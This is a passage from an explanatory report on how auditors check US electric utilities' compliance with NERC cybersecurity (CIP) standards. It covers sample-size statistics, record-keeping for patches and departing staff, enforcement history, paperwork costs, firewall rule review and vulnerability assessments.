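RAT-STATS can also generate spares, which NERC suggests using when evidence for a chosen device is inapplicable or unavailable. Replacing a device does no harm if the requirement doesn't apply to it. But a utility is probably more likely to lack records for a device it has neglected, so replacing devices because their evidence is missing would remove likely failures and make the sample look cleaner than the network is. It would be safer to keep such a device in the sample and treat the missing record as a possible failure.

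### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that the auditors draw 29 devices at random from a very long list and all 29 comply. Let p be the true share of devices on the list that break the rule. The chance that one randomly chosen device complies is 1 − p, and the chance that all 29 do is (1 − p)^29. If p were 20 per cent, a clean sample would come up less than 1 per cent of the time, so the auditors can safely reject a failure rate that high. At 95 per cent confidence, they reject every value of p that would give a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)^29 = 0.05, which gives

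p = 1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 9.8%.

With 33 clean devices, the same calculation gives about 8.7 per cent. After a perfect result, auditors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one device in ten breaks the rule. If the list has exactly 1,000 devices and each can be picked only once, a clean sample of 29 is still consistent with 96 bad devices.

If the auditors wanted 99 per cent confidence instead of 95, the limit for 29 clean devices would rise from 9.8 to 14.7 per cent, and they would need 44 clean devices to bring it back to about 10 per cent. NERC recommends staying at 95 per cent because higher confidence widens the range, but acknowledges that a larger sample would offset this.

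NERC notes under Table A that the stated confidence applies to the smallest list in each band, so a clean sample from a longer list in the same band can prove much less. If auditors check nine devices from a list of ten and find no problems, at most one device can be bad. If the list has 19 devices, ten go unchecked, and a clean sample of nine can't rule out four bad devices, or 21 per cent of the list.

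All these figures account only for sampling error. NERC's glossary links the confidence level to assurance that the information reviewed is correct and accurate, which is misleading because random sampling doesn't test whether the records are true. If the evidence reveals only half of the real failures, a clean sample of 29 devices is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 20 per cent.

### The chance of finding one bad device

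An intruder may need only one badly protected device. The auditors' chance of drawing it is a different calculation from the one above. If d devices out of 1,000 are bad, the chance that a random sample of 29 contains at least one of them is

1 − C(1000 − d, 29) ÷ C(1000, 29),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

| Bad devices among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 29 contains at least one |
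|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 13.7% |
| 10 | 25.6% |
| 20 | 44.8% |
| 50 | 77.9% |
| 100 | 95.5% |

A utility that neglects a rule on a tenth of its devices will therefore almost certainly have a failure in the sample, but one that neglects it on only ten devices, or 1 per cent, will have a clean sample about three times in four. The auditors would have to examine 258 devices to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those ten. If only one device were bad, they would have to examine 950 to have the same chance of catching it.

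The chance of finding a bad device is smaller still on a larger network. Suppose a utility has 40 substations with 40 devices each, and one of the 1,600 devices is bad. In a two-stage draw, the auditors first choose eight substations, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of including the right one. They then draw 29 of the 320 devices at those eight. If the bad device is among the 320, they have about a 9 per cent chance of drawing it, so the overall chance is about 1.8 per cent. A single draw of 33 from the full list would do little better, at 2.1 per cent.

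Sampling in two stages reduces the chance of catching a failure more when failures cluster. Suppose this utility has 40 bad devices, one at each substation. The two-stage draw has about a 54 per cent chance of catching at least one. If all 40 are at the same substation, perhaps because one technician set them all up wrongly, the chance falls to about 20 per cent, because the auditors have to choose that substation first. The single draw of 33 would have about a 57 per cent chance in either case. An intruder might well prefer the clustered case, since 40 weak devices at one substation offer many ways to proceed.

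Short-lived openings are harder to catch. If an engineer opened a port on one of 1,000 devices for two weeks during a three-year audit period, the auditors would have to sample that device and ask about a date in those two weeks. If they sampled 29 devices and asked about one random date, their chance of catching it would be about 1 in 2,700. They would do much better with continuous records for the whole period, if the opening left a trace in them.

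A small random sample lets auditors estimate fairly well how consistently a utility follows a rule, but it is a poor way to find a rare exception. An intruder who can reach the network can try every address, not just a sample of 29.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors. Not every failure gives an intruder a way in. A late patch on a relay without outside connections, for example, may be of no use to an intruder who hasn't already got past the firewall. Sampling also gives utilities a reason to keep the records for every device in order before the audit if they can't predict which ones the auditors will choose.

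### Larger and smaller samples

An audit team leader or compliance manager can reduce the sample sizes in Table A if the utility poses little inherent risk or has good internal controls. A smaller sample gives less assurance. Ten clean devices from a long list are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, so the auditors must rely on their opinion of the controls for the remaining assurance. They can also consider samples that the utility has examined itself, once they have verified that the work was unbiased, independent, complete, statistically based and well documented.

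Auditors may also enlarge a sample because of what they learn during the audit. Where a standard sets no retention period, they normally concentrate on the most recent two years, but they can go further back if the first items show irregularities. Under Texas RE's *2024 ERO Implementation Plan* (2023), the auditors' feedback on a utility can also change the interval, scope, method or sampling of later monitoring. Enlarging a sample in response to failures helps most with common problems. If ten devices in 1,000 are bad, a first sample of 29 will usually miss all of them, and the auditors will have no reason to look further.

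When a utility operates in several regions, NERC does not specify whether auditors should draw 33 items in each region or 33 in all, so the regional entities involved have to agree on an approach. A sample of 33 across the whole company supports a conclusion about the company, but a region with a tenth of the devices would contribute only about three items. If a utility has changed from one version of a standard to another during the audit period, as some will before July 2028, auditors may sample from both versions or concentrate on one.

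### Choosing the risky items

The arithmetic above assumes a random sample, but auditors don't have to choose every item at random. NERC expects them to add items chosen by judgment when those better suit the purpose of the test. For example, an auditor who has the utility's device list can add machines that accept remote sessions from vendors or have dial-up connections.

This can improve the odds considerably. Suppose the auditors narrow 1,000 devices to the 50 that an outsider could most easily reach, and examine 29 of those. If the one bad device is among the 50, their chance of examining it rises from about 3 to 58 per cent. With a little more work, they could examine all 50. If the bad device is somewhere else, they have no chance of finding it, so the benefit depends on whether the auditors choose the same devices an intruder would.

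NERC warns in the handbook that judgmental selection deliberately biases the sample, and that auditors can't extrapolate from it to the whole population. This matters mostly when the sample is clean, because a failure on a hand-picked firewall is a potential noncompliance however the auditors chose it. If ten hand-picked firewalls are clean, the auditors can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate among the others, and a utility may well take special care of the equipment that auditors usually ask about. When auditors combine 29 random devices with ten chosen ones, they can base the 9.8 per cent limit only on the 29.

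Travel can bias a sample too. NERC's example of a criterion for choosing sites to visit is substations within a 60-mile radius. Auditors may pick devices at random at those sites, but the result applies only to those sites. A remote, unstaffed substation may be in worse condition than a closer one, and auditors are less likely to see it.

### Devices that are missing from the list

These calculations assume a complete list, but the utility fills in the detail tabs that auditors sample from. A device or contractor missing from those tabs can't appear in a sample of any size. If the utility rates a control centre too low, all the devices there drop off the mandatory list.

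NERC tells auditors to check a population for integrity and completeness before they sample from it, and the sampling form has a line for this. To test whether a device list is complete, an auditor must pick a device in the rack and look for it on the list, because finding a listed device in its rack confirms only that the device exists.

The earlier arithmetic applies here too. If auditors picked 29 devices at random from a utility's equipment rooms and found every one on the list, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than about a tenth of the equipment in those rooms was unlisted. In practice, auditors are unlikely to pick at random, and under Table A they visit only about four sites.

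In its example for FAC-008, a standard on the capacity ratings of power equipment, NERC recommends verifying lists by physical inspection. Transformers are hard to overlook, but a small modem behind a cabinet is much easier to miss, and a virtual machine isn't visible in a rack at all.

Auditors could find a bad decision through the Level 1 request about devices that the utility considered but left out. For example, the utility may have excluded an engineer's workstation because someone assumed that its misuse couldn't affect the grid within 15 minutes. The request won't reveal devices that nobody considered.

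To find such a device, the auditors need records made for another purpose. Besides the network diagram, they could compare the device list with the purchases in the procurement tab or with a network switch's table of connected machines. Each comparison is another chance to find a forgotten device. NERC sets sample sizes in Table A but no minimum for these comparisons, so how thoroughly the list is checked depends largely on the audit team.

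## Patches and departing staff: keeping a record of every instance

Some CIP duties arise each time something happens, and the utility needs a separate record for each occasion. Requirement R2 of NERC's *CIP-007-6* covers security patches, the updates that fix weaknesses in software. Requirement R5 of *CIP-004-7*, which took effect on 1 January 2024, requires the utility to remove access for people who leave the company or change jobs. Both versions are still enforceable in December 2026, except at a utility that has switched early to the virtualization standards.

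### The four steps for a patch

R2 covers high-impact and medium-impact systems and the equipment that protects them. It includes machines with no network connection, since someone could still infect them with a flash drive.

Part 2.1 requires the utility to have a documented process for tracking, evaluating and installing patches, and to identify the sources it watches for new ones. A source can be the maker of an operating system, the vendor of a control system, or a public catalogue such as the National Vulnerability Database. The choice of source determines when the utility's deadlines begin. Control-system vendors often test an operating-system patch before approving it for their own products. If the utility names such a vendor as its source, its deadlines run from the vendor's approval, although attackers could study the original patch from the day it came out.

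Under Part 2.2, the utility must check its patch sources at least once every 35 calendar days and evaluate whether each new security patch applies to its equipment. If a patch is for a component the utility hasn't installed, it does not apply, and the utility records the reason. *CIP 201*, a set of training slides from the regional entity Texas RE, also excludes patches for components that are installed but not enabled. This is sensible as long as the component stays off. If an engineer turns it on a year later, it will still have the old flaw, and the next evaluation will miss the patch because it covers only new ones.

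Part 2.3 gives the utility 35 calendar days after the evaluation ends to install each applicable patch, write a dated mitigation plan for it, or revise an existing plan. A mitigation plan sets out what the utility will do about the weakness the patch fixes, and by when. Under Part 2.4, the utility must carry out the plan on time unless its CIP Senior Manager (the executive accountable for compliance with the standards) or a delegate approves a revision or an extension.

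If a source releases a patch the day after an evaluation, the utility can take about 70 days to act on it, and may have only a plan by then. There is no limit on how long the plan can take. In the guidance attached to the standard, NERC accepts a time frame such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". A plan can also consist entirely of steps the utility has already taken, so that it counts as complete once it is written down. The utility needs no outside approval to decide that a patch is too risky to install.

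This latitude is sensible because a patch can crash a control system, and utilities may refuse all changes during a heatwave or a storm. NERC says the main aim of R2 is for utilities to be aware of and manage known vulnerabilities, and that R2 isn't strictly an "install every security patch" rule. *Security Patch Management*, a short article by the regional entity Texas RE, overstates R2 by saying it requires utilities to patch vulnerabilities in third-party software.

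### The records for one patch on one server

Suppose a server in a control centre needs a patch, but the utility can't restart it until an outage in September. The table tracks the patch from release to installation.

| Date | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | The utility lists the maker of the server's operating system as a source (Part 2.1) | Patch process and source list |
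| 3 March | The maker releases the patch | The maker's dated notice |
| 10 March | An engineer finishes the monthly evaluation and finds that the patch applies (Part 2.2) | Dated evaluation with the result for this patch |
| 8 April | The utility writes a mitigation plan, six days before its deadline (Part 2.3) | Dated plan with actions and a time frame |
| 9 April | An engineer turns off the vulnerable service until the outage | Work ticket or configuration file |
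| 20 September | The outage slips to October, and the senior manager approves an extension (Part 2.4) | Dated approval |
| 17 October | An engineer installs the patch | Installation record and completed plan |

The utility complied throughout, although it installed the patch 228 days after its release. An intruder could have exploited the weakness for the first 37 days, until the engineer turned off the service. If the plan had not included that step, the weakness could have remained exploitable for all 228 days, and the auditor would have had to decide whether a plan that only scheduled the installation was adequate.

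If the engineer had installed the patch by 14 April, the utility would not have needed the plan, the work ticket or the extension. Either way, installing the patch changes the server's approved configuration, which creates further records under CIP-010.

NERC's draft worksheet for the next version of CIP-007, in which R2 has nearly the same wording, shows how an auditor would use these records. For each source, the auditor verifies that the utility evaluated patches at least every 35 days and checks the results. For each applicable patch, the auditor verifies that within 35 days the utility either installed it on all the devices that needed it or created or revised a plan. For each completed plan, the auditor checks that the utility carried out every provision on time and that the right person approved any extension. One plan can cover many patches, but its actions must address the weakness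 that each patch fixes.

### The records for a whole utility

The number of records rises quickly with the number of devices. Suppose a hypothetical utility has 1,000 devices and 40 patch sources over a three-year audit period. It evaluates every source monthly, for a total of 36 rounds, and each source releases three security patches a month. Half of these patches apply to something the utility owns, and each applicable patch affects 25 devices on average. The utility installs 80 per cent of the applicable patches within 35 days and writes plans for the rest. Each plan covers four patches, and one plan in four needs an extension.

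| Record | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of a source | 40 × 36 | 1,440 |
| Decisions on whether a patch applies | 40 × 3 × 36 | 4,320 |
| Installations, one per patch and device | 1,728 × 25 | 43,200 |
| Mitigation plans | 432 ÷ 4 | 108 |
| Proofs of mitigation, one per patch and device | 432 × 25 | 10,800 |
| Approved extensions | 108 ÷ 4 | 27 |
| Total | | 59,895 |

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Servers receive far more patches than relays do. A utility can also group its evidence, so one export from a patch management tool might contain thousands of these records, but an auditor could still find an error in any line.

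In this example, the utility must handle 54,000 combinations of patch and device. If its staff and software handle 99.9 per cent of them correctly, 54 will go wrong. To have a 50 per cent chance of going three years without an error, the utility would have to keep its error rate to about one in 78,000, assuming that errors are independent.

An auditor who sampled 29 of the 1,000 devices and checked every patch on them would examine about 1,566 combinations of device and patch. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the auditor would have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A small sample of devices can easily reveal a lapse in a duty that recurs every month, even though it would rarely include the one bad device on a network.

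### One dismissed employee

R5 of CIP-004 works similarly, but it covers people and sets much shorter deadlines. Suppose a utility dismisses an engineer from a high-impact control centre at 14:00 on Monday 2 March 2026. The table lists what NERC requires and the evidence it suggests.

| Deadline | What the utility must do | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 on Tuesday 3 March | Remove her ability to enter protected areas unescorted and to log in remotely (Part 5.1) | Dated sign-off form, and logs or another demonstration that she no longer has access |
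| End of Tuesday 3 March | Remove her ability to use the access she was given to sensitive information about grid systems (R6, Part 6.3) | Dated revocation records |
| Wednesday 1 April | Revoke her individual accounts (Part 5.3) | Dated sign-off form |
| Wednesday 1 April | Change the passwords of shared accounts that she knew (Part 5.4) | Dated sign-off form |

The utility must cut off her physical and remote access within 24 hours, but it can delete her accounts later. It can disable her badge and remote login on Monday afternoon and leave her account on a control-room server until the end of the month. She can no longer reach that server by her usual routes, but an intruder who is already on the network and has her password could use the account for up to 30 days.

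The utility can take longer to change shared passwords if it documents "extenuating operating circumstances", such as a storm that makes changes to the control system unwise. It must then change the passwords within ten days after those circumstances end.

If the engineer had moved to another department, Part 5.2 would have required the utility to revoke her individual accounts and physical access by the end of the next calendar day after it determined that she no longer needed them. Because the utility makes that determination itself, a manager who asks her to help her old team for six months also delays the deadline by six months. An auditor can check that the utility met the deadline but can't easily show that the utility set it too late.

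The 30-day duties apply only to high-impact systems and the equipment that controls or monitors electronic access to them. At a medium-impact substation with outside connections, the utility must cut off a dismissed technician's physical and remote access within 24 hours, but R5 doesn't require it to change a shared password that the technician knew. Under a separate rule in NERC's CIP-007, the utility must change such a password at least every 15 months, where technically feasible, if the password is the only form of login protection. The utility should find the technician's individual account sooner, because another part of CIP-004 requires it to check every calendar quarter that everyone with active access has an authorisation record. R5 doesn't apply to medium-impact systems without outside connections.

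Contractors are harder to track, because the utility may not know when another company dismisses someone. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis for utilities that plan to use virtual machines, notes that a utility must demonstrate compliance even for third parties' work. It advises utilities to secure vendors' help in their contracts, since an auditor on site may want a vendor's documents overnight.

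### Comparing personnel dates with the logs

The auditor begins with the personnel tab of the Evidence Request Tool, picks a sample of people who left, and asks for the records of each departure. The engineer's records might contain the following entries.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Personnel department's file | Dismissed on Monday 2 March at 14:00 |
| Manager's sign-off form | All access removed on Monday 2 March at 16:10 |
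| Badge system log | Badge disabled on Monday 2 March at 15:05 |
| Remote-access server log | Account disabled on Wednesday 4 March at 09:40 |

The engineer's badge was deactivated on time, but her remote login stayed active for 43 hours and 40 minutes after her dismissal, nearly 20 hours past the 24-hour limit. Her manager had already signed the form, so an auditor who had only the form would have recorded no finding. Perhaps the manager sent a request to the IT department and assumed that someone would act on it at once.

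The personnel file matters as much as the logs, because the auditor needs to know when the 24 hours began. According to NERC's user guide, the personnel tab has a field for the date a person left but none for the time. If a utility dismissed someone on Monday and disabled the remote login on Tuesday afternoon, the auditor can't tell from the tab whether the utility met the deadline.

The auditor may also want to know whether anyone used the account during the extra 20 hours, but this is often impossible to establish. Utilities must keep evidence of compliance for three years, but CIP-007 requires them to keep logs of successful and failed logins for only 90 days. If the dismissal took place two years before the audit, the utility should still be able to prove when it disabled the account, but it may have deleted the login records.

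### Why two records are stronger than one

A form and a log tend to be wrong for different reasons. A manager may sign a form out of habit or under pressure to meet a deadline. A server records when someone disabled an account, regardless of what the manager believed, but not when the person left. A late removal can pass unnoticed only if the form and the log are both wrong or misleading in ways that are consistent with each other.

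Suppose each record would fail to show a late removal one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both records would fail to show it one time in a hundred. Someone who wanted to conceal a late removal would have to alter both a server log and a form, and might need help from a colleague in another department.

This advantage disappears if both records come from the same source. Many companies use software that disables an account and then fills in the form automatically. If the software marks the task as done when it sends the command, and the server never carries it out, the form will be wrong, and so will a log exported from the same software. The auditor would do better to ask for the server's own log, or to watch an administrator look up the account.

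NERC suggests both a sign-off form and logs as evidence for the 24-hour duty, but only a form for individual accounts and shared passwords. The evidence is therefore weakest for shared passwords, where a mistake is also hard to notice because the account stays active whether or not anyone has changed its password. An auditor can still ask for the system's record of the last password change.

A patch management tool may report a patch as installed when the server still needs a restart before the fix takes effect. An auditor could catch this by comparing the tool's export with the software version on the server. However, NERC lists the export and a check of the version on the device as alternative forms of evidence, so a utility can offer either.

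### Why one miss is enough

R2 and R5 do not allow for occasional failures. The duty to remove access within 24 hours applies to each person, and the patch duty applies to each applicable patch. Both standards include a table of severity levels, which grade how far a utility fell short. In the table for the 24-hour duty, failing to remove access for one person is a "moderate" violation, for two people a "high" one, and for three or more a "severe" one.

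This scale counts the people whose removals were missed, regardless of how many people left. A utility that missed three removals out of 2,000 would be at the same level as one that missed three out of three.

The scale for patches is odder. If a utility takes no action on an applicable patch until more than 65 days after the evaluation, its violation is "high". If it writes a sensible plan on time but finishes the work a day late without an approved extension, its violation is "severe". The first utility may have been much easier to break into, but severity levels measure how far a utility departed from the text of the requirement. Enforcement staff assess the risk to the grid separately.

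A lost record can also count as a miss, and Morgan Lewis warns that failing to demonstrate compliance will often lead to a finding of noncompliance.

### The attempt to write tolerance into the standards

NERC once tried to make the standards themselves more forgiving. Its board adopted version 5 of the CIP standards in November 2012. Seventeen of its requirements, including those on patches and on removing access, said that a utility had to implement its processes "in a manner that identifies, assesses, and corrects deficiencies". A utility with a sound process for finding and fixing its own mistakes was not meant to break the requirement each time it made one. If it discovered the engineer's forgotten remote login, worked out the cause and corrected it, it might have had no violation to report.

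FERC approved version 5 in Order No. 791 on 22 November 2013 but rejected this wording. It supported moving away from zero tolerance but found the phrase too vague, because neither utilities nor auditors had a definition that would separate an adequate process for correcting mistakes from an inadequate one. FERC told NERC to remove or rework the phrase, and preferred that NERC deal with minor lapses through its enforcement programme instead of the text of the standards.

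NERC removed the phrase. Its board adopted the first revised standards in November 2014 and a further revision in February 2015, and FERC approved CIP-004-6 and CIP-007-6 on 21 January 2016. CIP-007-6 is still in force, and CIP-004-7 also omits the phrase.

The tolerance moved to the enforcement stage. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council's *2022 Fall Conference Day 1 Slide Deck* (2022) lists four ways to resolve a violation. A "compliance exception", which NERC introduced after Order No. 791, is for minimal risks and carries no penalty. The older "Find, Fix, Track" is also for lesser risks and normally ends without a penalty. A "spreadsheet notice of penalty" is a short form for more significant cases, and a "full notice of penalty" is for the most serious. The utility has to correct the problem in all four cases.

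NPCC was also writing internal guidance for its enforcement staff, with criteria for judging the risk of violations, and by 2022 had finished it for CIP-004-6 and CIP-007-6, among other standards. The forgotten remote login would probably count as a minimal risk if nobody had used it and the utility had found it within days.

Under the wording proposed in 2012, the utility would have decided first whether a lapse was minor, and an auditor would have reviewed its whole process for finding and correcting mistakes. Now a lapse is a potential noncompliance from the start, and the regional entity judges its importance. This creates more paperwork, but it also gives regulators a count of the lapses they learn about.

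### The case for and against strict duties

The best argument for judging every instance is that an auditor can settle most cases by comparing two dates. Two auditors should agree on whether a utility disabled an account within 24 hours, but they could easily disagree on whether its process for learning from late removals is good enough. FERC made much the same objection in 2013.

Strict duties are also harder to evade. A utility can't use a good average to make up for one forgotten account, which may be all an intruder needs. To keep a record for every device and person, the utility must know which devices and people it has, which is useful to it when it is attacked.

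The main argument against these requirements is that they divert effort from security to proof. In the example above, the utility's engineers made 4,320 decisions on whether a patch applied, and they had to document even the half of the patches that turned out to be irrelevant. The same 35-day deadlines apply to a weakness that attackers are already using and to one that nobody outside the building can reach. An engineer who has to clear 60 patches by Friday has a reason to start with the easy ones, and can meet the deadline with a mitigation plan instead of a repair.

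Risk-based enforcement only partly addresses this complaint. It spares the utility a fine for a minor lapse, but the utility must still keep all the records, investigate and correct the lapse, and deal with the regional entity about it.

The argument for strictness seems stronger for departing staff than for patches. If the invented utility has 600 people with access and a tenth of them leave each year, it has 180 departures in three years. At seven records each, it must keep 1,260 records, compared with nearly 60,000 for patches. Every forgotten remote login could also let in a known person who may have a grievance. Patches vary much more in importance, and the strict part of R2 applies to the utility's decision about a patch and to a deadline it often sets itself. A shorter deadline for the most dangerous weaknesses, with lighter record-keeping for the rest, would probably give an intruder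 fewer chances for the same effort by the utility.

Virtual machines may make device-by-device records less practical. Morgan Lewis notes that utilities can create, copy and delete them dynamically, and expects compliance programmes to focus less on individual hardware. A utility that rebuilds 200 virtual machines from one patched template could reasonably offer proof that it patched the template, but it would also need to show that none of the 200 was still running the unpatched version.

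### What the record-keeping costs

FERC estimates the paperwork burden of the CIP standards under an information collection called FERC-725B, which it must renew periodically under the Paperwork Reduction Act. In its latest notice, in the Federal Register (2026) of 17 February, FERC estimates the total at 833,369 hours and about $64.4 million a year.

| Standards | Companies | Hours a year | Cost a year |
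|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003 | 1,579 | 384,635 | $29.7 million |
| CIP-002 and CIP-004 to CIP-011 | 400 | 240,000 | $18.6 million |
| CIP-012 | 1,460 | 60,092 | $4.6 million |
| CIP-013 | 400 | 12,000 | $0.9 million |
| CIP-014 | 321 | 642 | $0.05 million |
| CIP-015 | 400 | 136,000 | $10.5 million |

These figures cover staff time, which FERC values at $77.30 an hour, the average of a manager's and an electrical engineer's pay and benefits. The notice does not list patch management software, test equipment or the work of making systems more secure. The total also includes 136,000 hours for CIP-015, which is not yet mandatory. For several other standards, FERC names the versions that will replace the current ones.

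In the row for CIP-012, FERC lists 1,460 companies with one response each but calculates the burden from 724 responses. If all 1,460 responded, the hours for that standard would roughly double.

The notice gives no separate figure for patches or departing staff. Both fall within the second row of the table, where FERC allows each company 600 hours (less than a third of one full-time job), or $46,380, for nine standards together.

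FERC's figure of 600 hours looks low for a large utility. The invented utility would produce about 20,000 patch records a year. Even if its staff spent all 600 hours on these records and none on the other requirements, they would have less than two minutes for each. FERC's figure is an average over 400 companies, some of them small, and software can generate most installation records in bulk. But people still have to decide which patches apply, write the plans and explain the exceptions, so the actual time needed at a company with thousands of devices is probably several times higher.

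### What the records show about an intruder

A reliable installation record shows that an intruder can no longer use a particular known weakness on a particular device. This matters because attackers often use weaknesses that already have patches. The dates also show how long the weakness was open, though few auditors would have reason to calculate this when the utility met every deadline.

The record doesn't cover weaknesses that the vendor hasn't discovered, or that an attacker has found and kept secret. R2 also doesn't cover some publicly known weaknesses, because its deadlines start only when a source releases a patch. If the vendor of an old controller has gone out of business, NERC doesn't require a patch source for it. The utility documents that no source exists, and an auditor can accept this even if instructions for attacking the controller are online. The utility may have protected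 the controller in some other way, but R2 doesn't require it to.

A good removal record shows that a former employee's badge or account no longer works, for her or for anyone who has stolen her password. It does not show whether she copied network diagrams before she left or created an extra account under another name. Software accounts, including those used by AI tools, have no departure date from which to count the deadline for removing access.

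R5 also doesn't help against an intruder who has stolen a current employee's password. The employee is authorised, the account should be active, and a login with the right password looks much like any other. The utility might notice if the login came at three in the morning or from an unfamiliar address. CIP-007 requires it to log successful logins and, for high-impact systems, to review a summary or sample of the logged events at least every 15 days, so a careful intruder could have two weeks on the network before anyone looks.

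## Firewall rules, vulnerability assessments and staged attacks

Records of patches and departures show whether a utility closed specific security gaps on time. Two other requirements address more directly whether an outsider could get in. R1 of CIP-005 governs the firewalls around control networks, and R3 of CIP-010 requires utilities to search their own systems for weaknesses. Large European financial firms and US nuclear power plants have to go further and let skilled people carry out staged attacks on them.

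### The firewall files

Under R1 of CIP-005-7, a utility must put every networked device in its high-impact and medium-impact systems inside an electronic perimeter. Outside traffic may cross the perimeter only at identified access points, which are usually firewall interfaces. Part 1.3 requires the utility to set inbound and outbound permissions at each access point, give the reason for them, and deny all other access by default. The utility must also have a way to detect malicious traffic at the access points of control centres.

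The utility lists each access point on a tab of the Evidence Request Tool, giving its interface (for example, "Gi0/1"), its address, the firewall it belongs to and the perimeter it guards. A TRUE or FALSE column records whether the access point changed during the audit period, which could help auditors decide where to look. NERC's examples of a change are new addresses, a new architecture and a different routing technology. A utility that changed only the firewall's rules might reasonably enter FALSE, although the rules matter more to an intruder than the changes NERC lists.

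Firewall rules are in the configuration files, which engineers can export from firewalls, routers and switches. Auditors request these files at Level 1. According to NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) V5.0 to v6.0 Change List* (2022), a revision that year extended the request to each access point and to equipment inside the listed perimeters. The sample limits of 29 and 33 therefore don't restrict what auditors receive, and they are more likely to find one bad firewall than one unpatched server. They still have to read the files, though, and a large utility may have dozens of firewalls with hundreds of rules each.

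NERC suggests that utilities provide a list of firewall rules with a documented reason for each. A utility can write the reasons as comments in the configuration file or keep them in a spreadsheet. A comment stays with its rule, but a spreadsheet may no longer match the rules after an engineer inserts a new one and renumbers the rest.

Regional entities can add their own requests. For sampled devices that accept remote sessions, MRO asks for the IP configuration, which is the network settings reported by the device itself. These settings could reveal a second network card that connects the device to the office network and bypasses the firewall, a connection that would not appear in the firewall's own file.

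### Do auditors run their own analysis software?

NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) V6.0 to v7.0 Change List* (2023) lists a correction to a link in the configuration request. The link points to the website of Network Perception, which sells software that reads configuration files, maps the network and works out which machines can reach which others. The most likely explanation is that auditors load the files into this software, or at least want them in a format it can read. This public evidence is indirect, and it does not establish which regional entities use the software or how thoroughly.

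This kind of software is most useful where several firewalls stand between an intruder and a control server. One firewall may let the whole office network reach a file server, and another may let the file server reach the control network. Each rule can look reasonable by itself, and a person reading the two firewalls' configuration files weeks apart could easily miss the route they create together. The software analyses only the files it receives, so its map will omit a forgotten router. It also can't judge whether the utility needs a connection.

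### Reading a short rule set

A firewall might sit between a company's office network (10.10.0.0 to 10.10.255.255) and a control centre's perimeter (10.20.5.0 to 10.20.5.255). The firewall compares each new connection with its rules from the top down and applies the first one that matches.

| Rule | From | To | Service | Action | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote access server, 10.50.1.10 | Two engineering workstations inside the perimeter | Remote desktop (TCP port 3389) | Permit | Maintenance by authorised staff |
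| 2 | Control server, 10.20.5.20 | Neighbouring utility's control centre | Grid data exchange (TCP port 102) | Permit | Exchange of operating data |
| 3 | Whole office network | Whole perimeter | Any | Permit | Copying of operating data to the office database; IT support |
| 4 | Any | Any | Any | Deny | Default |

An auditor might start with the last rule, Rule 4, which meets the requirement to deny all other access if the list is applied to the right interface. Rules 1 and 2 each allow one service between named machines, and their stated reasons match what they permit.

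Rule 3 lets any of 65,536 office addresses connect to any of 256 addresses in the perimeter, on any port. Counting only TCP ports, that allows about 1.1 trillion combinations of source, destination and port (65,536 × 256 × 65,536), and copying the data needs only one. Because rule 3 would match first, the firewall would also never apply a rule added below it to block remote desktop sessions from the office.

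The utility can argue that rule 3 complies with Part 1.3, since the rule has a written reason, a default denial follows it, and Part 1.3 doesn't limit how broad a rule can be. Under NERC's guidance on an earlier version of CIP-005, a utility should know which addresses its systems need to communicate with, and should limit traffic at least to the company's own address space and preferably to particular subnets or machines. Rule 3 meets that minimum but doesn't limit traffic to particular subnets or machines.

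An auditor could reply that the reason covers one database connection and some unspecified support work, and does not explain why an office printer needs access to a control server. FERC staff advised utilities in 2017 to give each connection the least access it needs, in 2019 to remove obsolete and overly permissive rules, and in 2023 to restrict all inbound and outbound access. This advice isn't binding, but it suggests how federal auditors would read Part 1.3.

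R2 of CIP-005 gives auditors a clearer basis for judging rule 3. Remote users must go through an intermediate system, such as the server in rule 1, and must not connect directly to a device inside the perimeter. If "IT support" means technicians open remote sessions from their office computers, rule 3 lets them skip that server. In version 10 of the tool, NERC changed two requests on remote access so that auditors sample perimeters instead of individual devices, which should make this kind of route easier to notice.

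On these facts, an auditor would probably record a potential noncompliance with R2 if anyone had used the direct route. Part 1.3 is harder to judge. One auditor might find a potential noncompliance because the reason does not support the access, and another might record an area of concern.

The auditor could also ask for the firewall's traffic log. If the office database was the only machine that had used rule 3 in recent months, the utility could replace the rule with one that allows traffic only from that machine to one server on one port. The old rule would let an intruder who had tricked any office worker into opening a malicious attachment try every port on every control server. After the change, the intruder would first have to take over the database machine and then find a flaw in the service on that one port.

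The wording for low-impact systems is clearer on this point. CIP-003 requires utilities to permit only "necessary" access, but lets them decide what is necessary. FERC staff applied this requirement to a utility that had hired a contractor to confirm that its firewall rules were current and needed. The contractor didn't do the work, the utility didn't check, and unneeded inbound and outbound access stayed open.

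Even a strict rule set leaves some routes open. An intruder with a stolen password may come in through rule 1, which permits that type of session. Other intruders may bypass the firewall, which is why FERC staff recommended in 2017 that utilities physically inspect their systems for unidentified access points. A rule that someone added for a weekend and then deleted will appear only in change records or older copies of the configuration file.

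### Vulnerability assessments

R3 of CIP-010 has the utility look for weaknesses itself. The table gives the duties under version 4, which is in force.

| Part | Systems covered | When | What the utility must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | High-impact and medium-impact systems, and associated equipment such as firewalls and door controls | At least every 15 calendar months | A paper or active assessment |
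| 3.2 | High-impact systems | At least every 36 calendar months, where technically feasible | An active assessment in a test environment, or on the live system in a way that minimises harm |
| 3.3 | New devices in high-impact systems, on their protected networks or controlling electronic access to them | Before the device goes into service | An active assessment |
| 3.4 | All systems assessed under the other parts | After each assessment | Record the results and an action plan, with a planned completion date and the status of each action |

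In a paper assessment, staff read documents and settings. NERC's guidance on earlier versions of CIP-010 recommends that they review network connections, open ports, firewall rules, default accounts and passwords, and wireless access. In an active assessment, they use tools to check much the same things. They send traffic across the network to see which devices respond, list each device's open ports, and check for known flaws.

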